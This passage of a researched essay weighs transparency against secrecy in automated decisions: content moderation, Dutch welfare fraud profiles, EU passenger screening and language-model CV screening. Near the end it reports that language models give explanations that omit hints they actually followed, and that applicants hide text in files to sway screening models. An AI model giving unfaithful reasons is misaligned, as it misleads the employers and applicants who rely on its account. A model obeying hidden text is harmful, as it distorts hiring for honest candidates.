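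*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, and 37% said they did not understand why. Users who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) analysed 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's system hid or deleted comments whose scores passed certain thresholds, so the researchers compared comments just above a threshold with otherwise very similar ones just below it. People whose comments were deleted broke the rules less afterwards. They also commented less, but for a shorter time. In threads of up to 20 comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding comments had only small effects, which were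 not statistically significant.

This weakens the case for using quiet restrictions to improve behaviour, although they may still limit the harm a comment does. The study does not show that giving reasons caused the effect, because it compares deletion with no deletion rather than explained deletions with unexplained ones. It also provides little evidence about comments far from the threshold, such as obvious threats.

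### Evasion and silence

Some people use what they learn about a rule to get around it. Instagram blocked searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, which showed users which words it had banned. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users switched to misspelt versions, which became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used these variants, and their content was more harmful. The ban did not stop these communities, but the study cannot show that it caused the higher participation or the more harmful content, because the most committed users may have been the most likely to adopt the new spellings.

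People also use coded spellings to protect posts that the rules allow. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators. Some wrote "le$bian" because they expected the classifier to restrict videos containing the ordinary word. Cofone and Strandburg would call this error correction, and the eating disorder hashtags gaming. A classifier trained to flag odd spellings will catch both.

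Others post less than the rules allow. Duffy and Meisner (2023), in *Platform Governance at the Margins*, interviewed creators who belonged to marginalised groups or covered stigmatised subjects. Many saw moderation as uneven, and their responses ranged from trying to get around the algorithm to censoring themselves. Interviews like these cannot show how common self-censorship is. Platform data cannot easily show it either, because platforms don't file statements of reasons for posts that users decided not to write.

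Clearer reasons would help these creators more than they would help determined evaders. Someone who runs hundreds of accounts can find a filter's limits without notices, by posting from one account and checking from another whether the post is visible. A creator who depends on a single account cannot experiment like that. Platforms could tell her which post they restricted, which passage triggered the restriction and what the restriction does, without revealing the classifier's score or threshold. This would still help some evaders, but it would also let her tell whether she had broken a rule or the classifier had misclassified her post.

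## Secret risk profiles used by governments

A government looking for benefit fraud or drug smuggling has a stronger reason for secrecy than a platform or a lender, because the people it wants to find will try to change whatever gives them away. It can also argue that people still have fair warning because the rules of conduct are public. A benefit claimant must report her income and whom she lives with, and a passenger may not carry drugs. It can add that officials use the secret profile only to choose whom to check, and that someone who obeys the law should pass.

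This argument is unconvincing for the systems described here, because the checks are harmful and most of the people picked out had apparently done nothing wrong. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, Dutch welfare investigators may ask for bank statements or visit a claimant's home, where they reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes. People who obey the law therefore also have an interest in knowing what attracts suspicion.

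### What SyRI did

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") was a Dutch system that linked government databases to find possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The Hague District Court described how it worked in a judgment of 5 February 2020.

Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run a SyRI project. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, property, housing, debts, pensions and benefits. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and flagged anyone whose total reached a cut-off. The agency then restored the names of the people flagged and passed their data to a government inspectorate, whose analysts decided who was worth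 investigating.

The result was a risk report, which could stay in a register for two years. The bodies involved could use it, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The government did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. It announced each project in the official gazette, and anyone who asked could find out whether the register contained a report about them.

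A system that gives more points for rarer signs rates an unusual life as riskier than an ordinary one. Denmark has used a similar criterion to check whether people who claim benefits as single really are single. Its algorithm looks for "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, according to an article published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. An honest claimant can hardly plan around this criterion, because she does not know how other people live.

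The Dutch state refused to disclose SyRI's model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behavior. It gave only a few examples, such as someone who received social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple.

In an earlier Dutch project, starting in 2005, authorities in 65 municipalities compared welfare claimants' living situations with their water use. Very low use could suggest that a claimant was living with a partner elsewhere. A claimant who was doing this and knew about the check could defeat it by running the tap in her empty flat. This would be a clear case of gaming, since it takes little effort and leaves the fraud untouched. An honest claimant who usually showers at the gym could use the same knowledge to keep proof of where she lives, but the authorities cannot warn honest claimants without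 also warning dishonest ones.

### Why the court rejected the SyRI law

A coalition of human rights and privacy groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The court accepted much of the state's case, agreeing that the government should use new technology against fraud and that fraud weakens the solidarity on which social security depends. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute these figures.

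Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Any interference with private life has to pass the same two tests as in the *Sunday Times* case, foreseeability and necessity. The court expressly left open whether the SyRI law was foreseeable enough. It held that the law failed the necessity test because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

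Much of the court's reasoning concerned secrecy. The law did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and not a self-learning system, but the court could not verify this. The court also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

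The court also worried about discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Because it used so much data, the system might unintentionally link risk to poverty or an immigrant background, and outsiders could not check whether the safeguards prevented this. No independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. Each participating authority assessed only whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

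The ruling does not require risk models to be public. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to compensate for it. It also refused to order the state to disclose the models used in two projects, because the law's invalidity did not by itself oblige the state to do so. A future government could therefore argue that a secret model is lawful if an independent inspector can examine it.

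The state did not appeal, so the judgment is final, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

### Screening air passengers

Two years later, the EU's highest court considered a system for finding much rarer and more serious offences. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger data for flights into and out of the EU to a special unit in each member state. The data include itineraries, contact details and payment methods. The unit's software compares the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff then review each match.

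A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

The court cited a European Commission document reporting that, in 2018 and 2019, human review found at least five out of six people identified by the software to be false matches. This figure covers both the database comparisons and the criteria, so it does not measure how well the criteria work alone.

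Even a very selective system can produce such a result if the people it is meant to find are rare enough. Suppose 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and the software flags 80 of them along with 0.04% of everyone else, or about 400 people. Five out of six people flagged are then innocent, although an innocent passenger has only a 1 in 2,500 chance of being flagged.

The court thought that the errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, as long as the human review worked properly. The legal scholars Amanda Musco Eklund and Magdalena Brewczyńska object in Verfassungsblog's *Foreseeability and the Rule of Law in Data Protection* (2023) that this review also subjects the people flagged to closer surveillance. An innocent passenger flagged by mistake therefore comes under extra scrutiny even if the review corrects the error.

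The court set several limits on the criteria. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because the directive describes the criteria as "pre-determined". It also reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, a passenger may be unable to challenge the match effectively in court.

This leaves some doubt about whether the ruling allows a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed until staff approve a new version. Because someone has reviewed that model, the first reason may not apply to it, but its matches could be just as hard to explain. The ruling also does not guarantee passengers stable criteria, because the units must review them regularly, partly to reduce false matches, and need not announce the changes.

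The criteria also must not discriminate, even indirectly. They may concern how people behave when they prepare for and take a flight, and they must take account of facts that point towards innocence as well as guilt. This makes the criteria fairer, but it also strengthens the argument for hiding them, because smugglers can easily change their behaviour, unlike their ethnic origin, for example by booking their tickets earlier.

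### What a passenger may learn

The court ruled that during the administrative procedure, the authorities may refuse to show a passenger the criteria and the programs that apply them. But she must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she does, the court hearing her case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria, and she must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk.

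The judgment does not explain how someone can understand how the criteria work without knowing what they are. Suppose border officers search a woman because she paid cash for a one-way ticket the day before she flew. They could tell her that the program compares how and when people book with patterns from past smuggling cases, that it does not use nationality, and that an officer reviewed her match. That might be enough for her to decide whether to suspect discrimination, without telling her which habit to change before her next trip.

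Musco Eklund and Brewczyńska argue that the court's general limits leave the units wide discretion over criteria that are often secret. They concede that it is unreasonable to demand complete foreseeability in security matters, but they think automation calls for more foreseeability than the court required. Their criticism is strongest where a passenger never learns that she was flagged, because she then has no decision to challenge. She has to rely on data protection officers and national supervisory authorities, which must check that the processing is lawful.

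### What Rotterdam's model measured

The two courts dealt with the adaptation argument in the abstract. Two Dutch cities have made it possible to see what risk profiles contain, which helps in judging whether people could actually have exploited one.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. It selected about 1,000 people a year. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It was trained on earlier investigations, in which the city did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

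Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the model file from the city, which also accidentally disclosed the training data. To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. They tested the other variables in a similar way. Age mattered most, and younger people scored higher. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as otherwise identical men. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone was listed as having poor Dutch as when everyone was listed as having good Dutch.

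The journalists did not have investigation results for each group, so they could not tell whether the groups with higher scores also broke the rules more often. They also had to use the training data, which were not representative of the city's welfare recipients.

The table sorts some of the known variables from Rotterdam and from a later system in Amsterdam by whether the person could change them.

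| Variable | City | Could the person change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, number of children | Rotterdam | No |
| Length of current or last relationship | Rotterdam | Hardly |
| Caseworker's comments on appearance or attitude | Rotterdam | Only by making a better impression |
| Money problems | Rotterdam | Rarely, since they are often why people need welfare |
| Passing the Dutch language requirement | Rotterdam | Yes, but it may take years |
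| Number of housemates | Rotterdam | Yes, by moving or by not reporting someone |
| Earlier benefits or applications | Amsterdam | No |
| Number of addresses on file | Amsterdam | Not those already recorded |
| Assets | Amsterdam | Yes, by spending or hiding them |

People cannot easily change most of these variables, so most do not meet one of Cofone and Strandburg's prerequisites for gaming. Learning Dutch would not be gaming, since the city required it anyway. The state's argument is more plausible for housemates and assets, because someone who knew that these raised her score would have another reason to conceal them. But an authority that can check bank statements and visit homes does not depend entirely on what claimants report.

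However, people can also exploit a profile without gaming its variables, by changing the conduct that the authority is trying to detect. A single, Dutch-speaking man in Rotterdam could have learned from the model that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as he was, and then taken undeclared work with less fear of an investigation. This is probably the best argument for keeping even the unchangeable parts of a profile secret.

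The argument for secrecy is weaker if the profile is not very good. According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was only 50% better than picking people at random. In the city's random sample, about 21% of people had broken a rule in some way. If the 50% is relative to this rate, roughly 32% of the people the model selected would have broken a rule, and the other two-thirds or so would have been investigated for nothing.

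Secrecy also did not keep the rule stable. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and only about 70% of the variables in the first version remained in the last. The city suspended the model in 2021, saying that internal tests had found bias it could not remove, although it had never run a check for overrepresented groups that was already in the code.

### Amsterdam's more open system

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. It used a model called Smart Check to decide which new welfare applications needed closer investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people but find problems in a larger share of cases. It chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, limited it to 15 variables and sent applications with a score above 0.56 to investigators.

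Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted welfare recipients and advocates before using the model. Their objections led the city to drop age and other variables that could cause bias. It also left out gender, nationality and postcodes. The group still opposed the project, partly because it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city announced the system in a public register.

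In an early test on past applications, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city corrected this by reweighting the training cases. It then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results with the city's aims:

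| Aim | Result of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | More investigations |
| A larger share of investigations that find a problem | Barely any change |
| Wrongful investigations spread evenly between groups | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

The city ended the pilot in November 2023. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on consultants.

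Applicants could have read about the system in the public register, but there is no sign that they exploited it. The model's main problem in the pilot was flagging too many people who had done nothing wrong, whereas successful evasion would more likely have caused it to miss cheats. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because over half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people.

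The pilot is still weak evidence against the adaptation argument, because it lasted only a few months, few applicants are likely to have read the register, and the entry named only broad types of data, such as assets and housing. The Rotterdam case provides no direct evidence either, because the journalists published their analysis after the city had stopped using the model. A real test would resemble the Kenyan experiment. An authority would reveal its criteria to some randomly chosen claimants and then check all claimants equally thoroughly, whether or not they had seen the criteria.

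After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city had found in an earlier analysis that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to an official quoted by the Pulitzer Center, more than half of investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. Abandoning the algorithm did not make the checks more predictable, because applicants cannot see how caseworkers decide either.

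### Random checks

An authority can publish everything about a random check except who will be selected. If Rotterdam announced that it would draw 1,000 names a year by lot, recipients could do nothing to change their chances. They would also know that an investigation did not mean anyone suspected them. The man who felt safe because of his low score would be as likely to be investigated as everyone else.

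Rotterdam already used random checks alongside its model, and its figures allow a rough estimate of what the city would lose by using random checks alone. Of 1,000 people chosen at random, about 210 would have broken a rule. Of 1,000 chosen by the model, about 315 would have, if the model found violations 50% more often than random selection. With random checks alone, the city would therefore find about 105 fewer violations for every 1,000 investigations, and investigate about 105 more people who had done nothing wrong. Some voters might accept that loss in return for a system that treats everyone alike.

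Random checks are not a strong deterrent. If 1,000 out of 30,000 people are checked each year, each person has a 1 in 30 chance of being chosen. Someone who thinks only about money would still cheat unless getting caught cost at least 30 times what he expected to gain. But a secret profile with the same number of checks cannot raise the average chance, because it only moves checks from some people to others.

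For rare offences, random checks are almost useless. In the example of the million passengers, the software flagged 480 people and found 80 of the 100 involved in serious crime. If officers picked 480 passengers at random, they would find one of the 100 only about once in every 21 attempts. Random checks are therefore a fully public alternative to secret profiles for common violations of welfare rules, but not for terrorism or trafficking.

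An authority that uses a profile could make a fixed share of its checks random. People with low scores would then still face some chance of being checked. The authority would also learn how common violations are, which it cannot do by investigating only the people its model flags.

### Showing the profile to an inspector

Even if the authorities' best argument for secrecy is right, they can still show a profile to an inspector who is bound to secrecy, as Cofone and Strandburg propose for other systems. The passenger data judgment provides for this kind of oversight, and the SyRI law largely lacked it. An inspector could find out whether a profile discriminates, whether it works better than random selection and whether each criterion needs to be secret.

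Lighthouse Reports' work in Amsterdam shows how outsiders can test a system without seeing anyone's personal data. The journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on real cases and gave back only totals for each group. The journalists think this could be a model for other public systems, but they had to trust the city to report the figures honestly. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An official inspector should therefore have direct access to the data.

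Inspection does not tell people how to avoid suspicion. Authorities could help by publishing which records they compare, while keeping the cut-offs and the easily evaded indicators secret. A recently divorced woman would then know to check that every agency has recorded her as single. But a man who falsely claims to be single could also make his records match, so the authority would lose some useful evidence. An inspector could judge whether that loss justifies keeping this comparison secret, instead of accepting secrecy for the entire profile.

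### The position in 2026

None of the three Dutch welfare systems is known to have returned to use. The SyRI law has not been binding since the 2020 judgment. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports in 2023 that it was developing a replacement for its model with "maximum transparency", but declined to give details. An Amsterdam official said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applications.

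The passenger data judgment still applies when EU states screen travellers under the directive. They may use secret criteria, but not systems that change those criteria without supervision. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also provides for a register of high-risk AI systems.

Amsterdam's experience suggests that people will not learn much from registration alone. In 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry listed Smart Check as out of use. But it still included the city's statement, written before the pilot, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated almost all groups more equally. The entry did not mention the pilot's results.

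## Job applications screened by language models

Rotterdam kept its risk model secret, but it used a fixed list of 315 variables, and journalists who obtained the file could measure what raised a score. An employer that screens job applications with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may have no such list. Nobody at the company has decided, or can look up, how much a missing certificate or a two-year career gap counts against an applicant.

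### From an instruction to a score

The employer writes an instruction in ordinary language and gives it to the model along with the job description and the application. The model may reply with a score, a ranking or a recommendation. In an experiment on such screening, reported in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) told nine models to score candidates from 1 to 10. The instruction defined 1–3 as unqualified, 4–6 as relevant background but too little specific experience, 7–8 as a strong match and 9–10 as a perfect fit.

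An applicant who read this instruction would know what each score meant, but not which one she would get. Candidates whose CVs closely matched the job scored 4.83 on average, which means too little specific experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine models, gave the same candidates an average of 7.10, which means a strong match.

How much the choice of model matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. The nine models put candidates in nearly the same order, so an employer that interviews the ten best would pick much the same people with any of them. An employer that interviews everyone who scores at least 7 would get very different results from different models. Ranking avoids that problem, but it makes each applicant's result depend on who else applies.

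The same model may also score the same application differently the second time, because a language model writes its reply piece by piece and normally chooses each piece partly at random from the likely ones.

### When the score changes but the applicant does not

Pagan and colleagues measured this variation by scoring everything four times. They matched 50 real CVs to each of ten real job advertisements and had eleven models write a cover letter for every candidate, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. The standard deviation between repeats averaged no more than half a point for any of the nine evaluating models. Variation of that size can decide the outcome for a candidate close to the cut-off, though it hardly matters to one far from it. Automated interview scoring has similar problems. According to *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), Zhu and colleagues found that models differed in how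 consistently they repeated their own scores and how much they agreed with each other.

Rewording an application can change the result too. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each in five ways: with bullet points, with redundant phrases, in continuous prose, with an AI-like polish, and with the layout errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers then checked whether the same candidate in a pair still came out ahead after both CVs had changed in the same way. Depending on the model, the result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons.

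These figures include changes from a tie to a preference, and some of the pairs were equally qualified, so a change did not always put a weaker candidate ahead. The models were small ones that anyone can download, and large commercial models may well be more consistent. Even the best model tested, which picked the stronger candidate 78% of the time, changed its result in 30% of comparisons. A model can therefore be fairly accurate on average and still give different answers for the same facts.

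Model updates can also change how a CV is judged. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compared three OpenAI models as judges of CVs and found that their final judgments differed for 39% of the CVs. GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than its successor, GPT-5.2. An employer with a fixed cut-off could therefore make its standard stricter by installing an update, without meaning to or noticing.

### Whether models prefer their own writing

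Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour applications they wrote themselves. They used 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common, each with a short summary of the person's career. Several models wrote new summaries based on the rest of each CV. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, shown in random order because models may favour a text for its position.

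After a statistical adjustment for writing quality, the five larger models chose their own summaries over human-written ones by margins of 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means a model would choose its own text 91% of the time and the human text 9%. The researchers also had 18 people judge some of the pairs. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries, even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones.

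Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring rounds in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose a shortlist of four from ten CVs. Five of the CVs had summaries written by people, and five had summaries written by the model itself. Applicants with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation.

The researchers tried two remedies: telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, and taking a majority vote among the model and two much smaller ones. The table shows the remaining preference in percentage points.

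| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The majority vote is less impressive than it looks, because it would have halved the preference even if the two small models had chosen at random. It makes the process fairer to people who write their own CVs, but not necessarily more predictable.

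Pagan and colleagues found much weaker self-preference when AI wrote all the letters and the evaluators also saw the CV. The strongest effect was 0.22 points out of 10, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed none. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the evaluators saw only the summaries and the large preferences were for AI text over human text. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

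Small preferences can still keep people from getting interviews. In a test by Pagan and colleagues, when all 50 candidates for a job used the same model to write their letters, adding the letters pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top 25. About two more fell out in the worst case tested, where the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2.

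### What an applicant can do with these findings

An applicant rarely knows which model an employer uses, so she cannot easily choose a matching one to write her letter. Evaluators' preferences also depend on what they read. Letters by GPT-4o-mini did very well when evaluators read only the letter, but slightly worse than average when they also read the CV. Pagan and colleagues call the ranking a "moving target", and advice to use a particular model may stop being useful after the next update.

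Some broader advice looks safer. Evaluators rewarded a letter's match with the job advertisement more than any other feature, so an applicant can describe her real experience in the advertisement's terms. She can use a simple layout that software will read correctly. She can also have a capable model improve her wording, since Xu and colleagues found that most models preferred their own revisions of human-written summaries to the originals.

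Whether using AI to rewrite an application is gaming depends more on the applicant than on the tool. If a model would reject a good bookkeeper for her awkward English and she has an AI rewrite her CV truthfully, she is correcting an error in Cofone and Strandburg's sense. A weaker candidate who does the same and ranks above her gains something he does not deserve, even if every word in his CV is true. If the job is copywriting, the employer wants to know how well applicants write, so an AI-written letter is misleading whoever sends it. Some applicants also hide text in their files to influence the model, which is gaming because the employer learns nothing true about them from it.

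Widespread AI writing also makes applications less informative. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that AI writing led clients to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. One applicant cannot prevent this by writing her own letter, and she may lose an interview by trying. Employers can do more, because they choose the screening model and can test beforehand whether it gives human writing lower scores.

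### Trying out a decision in advance

There is also a good case that language models could become more predictable than human recruiters. A model can score fifty versions of a CV in minutes, whereas nobody can ask a recruiter to read that many before the deadline. It can also give reasons for its scores in plain words. An employer could test a model on thousands of invented applications, then use that same version throughout a recruitment round.

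Language models already respond fairly reliably to clear differences in qualifications. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, created CVs for 186 job descriptions, then made better and worse versions by adding preferred qualifications or removing required ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time, and larger and newer models generally did better. Results were similar across three wordings of the instruction.

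This suggests that showing a qualification the employer asked for will usually help. But real candidates seldom differ so clearly, and when two were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose between them. The three instructions produced similar results on average, but they may still have led to different decisions about individual candidates.

Showing applicants what the employer sees would be the simplest way to let them try out a decision. The software company Workday has a tool that compares the skills in a CV with those in a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). An applicant who saw "low" before submitting might realise that the software had missed a skill and describe it more clearly.

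However, unlimited attempts would let people exploit chance. Suppose an employer interviews anyone who scores at least 7 on any attempt. One applicant's true average is 6.5 and another's is 7.5. Their scores vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and neither changes a word between attempts.

| | Score from one run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker applicant passes on the first attempt | 16% | 2% |
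| Weaker applicant passes at least once in ten attempts | 82% | 21% |
| Stronger applicant fails on the first attempt | 16% | 2% |

An employer should therefore average several runs and limit the number of attempts, which would reduce the influence of chance on both the trial and the real decision.

Employers could also use the model only to extract facts, such as skills and years of experience, and then score those facts with a published points table. Chen and Xiao included a simple scorer of this kind as a check on their data. Its results never changed when a CV's presentation changed, but they had designed the test CVs so that it would succeed. With real CVs the model would sometimes extract the wrong facts, but applicants could see and correct them, which they cannot do with a model's overall impression.

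### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A trial score would be more useful if it came with the reasons that determined it. But a language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the process that produced the score. Douglas (2025) points out in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that Shapley values and similar methods only approximate a model this complex.

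A model that favours its own phrasing could, for example, give as its reason that the winning summary was "clearer", which would sound plausible but be of no use to the rejected applicant. The self-preference experiments do not show how often this happens, and Pagan and colleagues kept only the scores from the models' output. Tests outside hiring give reason for concern. Researchers put hints into questions and found that models often followed a hint that their explanations left out.

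An employer can test whether the reasons a model gives actually affect its scores. If the model writes that an applicant lacks experience with budgets, the employer can add that experience to a copy of her CV, have the model score it several times and see whether the score rises. Doing this for a large sample of applications would show which kinds of reasons are reliable enough to include in rejection letters. The same test would not work on a human recruiter, who would remember the first CV.

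### The Eightfold and Workday lawsuits

Two American lawsuits may affect what applicants can find out about automated screening and whom they can hold responsible for it. Neither case depends on whether the screening tools are language models.

In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software produces a "Match Score" for ranking candidates (ZwillGen, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*, 2026). They allege that the company collects data from online sources, including social media profiles, and gives people no opportunity to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The software also allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human reviews their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

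The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, which would bring them under the law that lets borrowers see and correct their credit reports. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give them a copy. If the applicants win, job seekers could therefore correct errors before being rejected, but the win would not show them how Eightfold calculates the scores.

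Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that it only makes software for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The legal theory was still untested in October, when Mills reviewed the case in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

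In the Workday case, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features and that all of them turned him down. He and three other named applicants claim that the tools discriminate by race, age, sex or disability. Strydom reports that the court has let them sue Workday as an agent of the employers over what its own AI does, but not over criteria that an employer chose. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

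More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse a wider class action. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

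If Workday's description is right, applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether an AI assessed them at all, let alone what counted against them.

### Rights to notice and explanation

Some US states are starting to deal with that problem. An Illinois law that took effect on 1 January 2026 requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Colorado's disclosure law, which also applies to banks, will take effect in January 2027. It replaces an earlier act. A federal judge suspended enforcement of that act in April 2026, during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*). An applicant who is told that an employer uses AI can choose a simpler layout or more literal wording, but she would learn more if the notice also named the model and version.

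The EU's AI Act treats automated hiring tools as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on such a tool can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so an employer cannot avoid it just by having a recruiter approve the model's choice.

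Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. For hiring tools, those rules would apply by December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so employers may argue that it has no effect on them until the postponed rules apply.

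Douglas thinks a right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to trace, and that fully automated decisions should be limited to those models. This is a serious objection to any claim about why a language model gave a particular score, but an employer can still explain how it used the score. It can truthfully tell an applicant that the model gave her 5 out of 10, that nobody read applications that scored below 7, and that the employer has since switched models. She would learn this only after the rejection, but she would know that the old score is little guide to her chances if she applies again.
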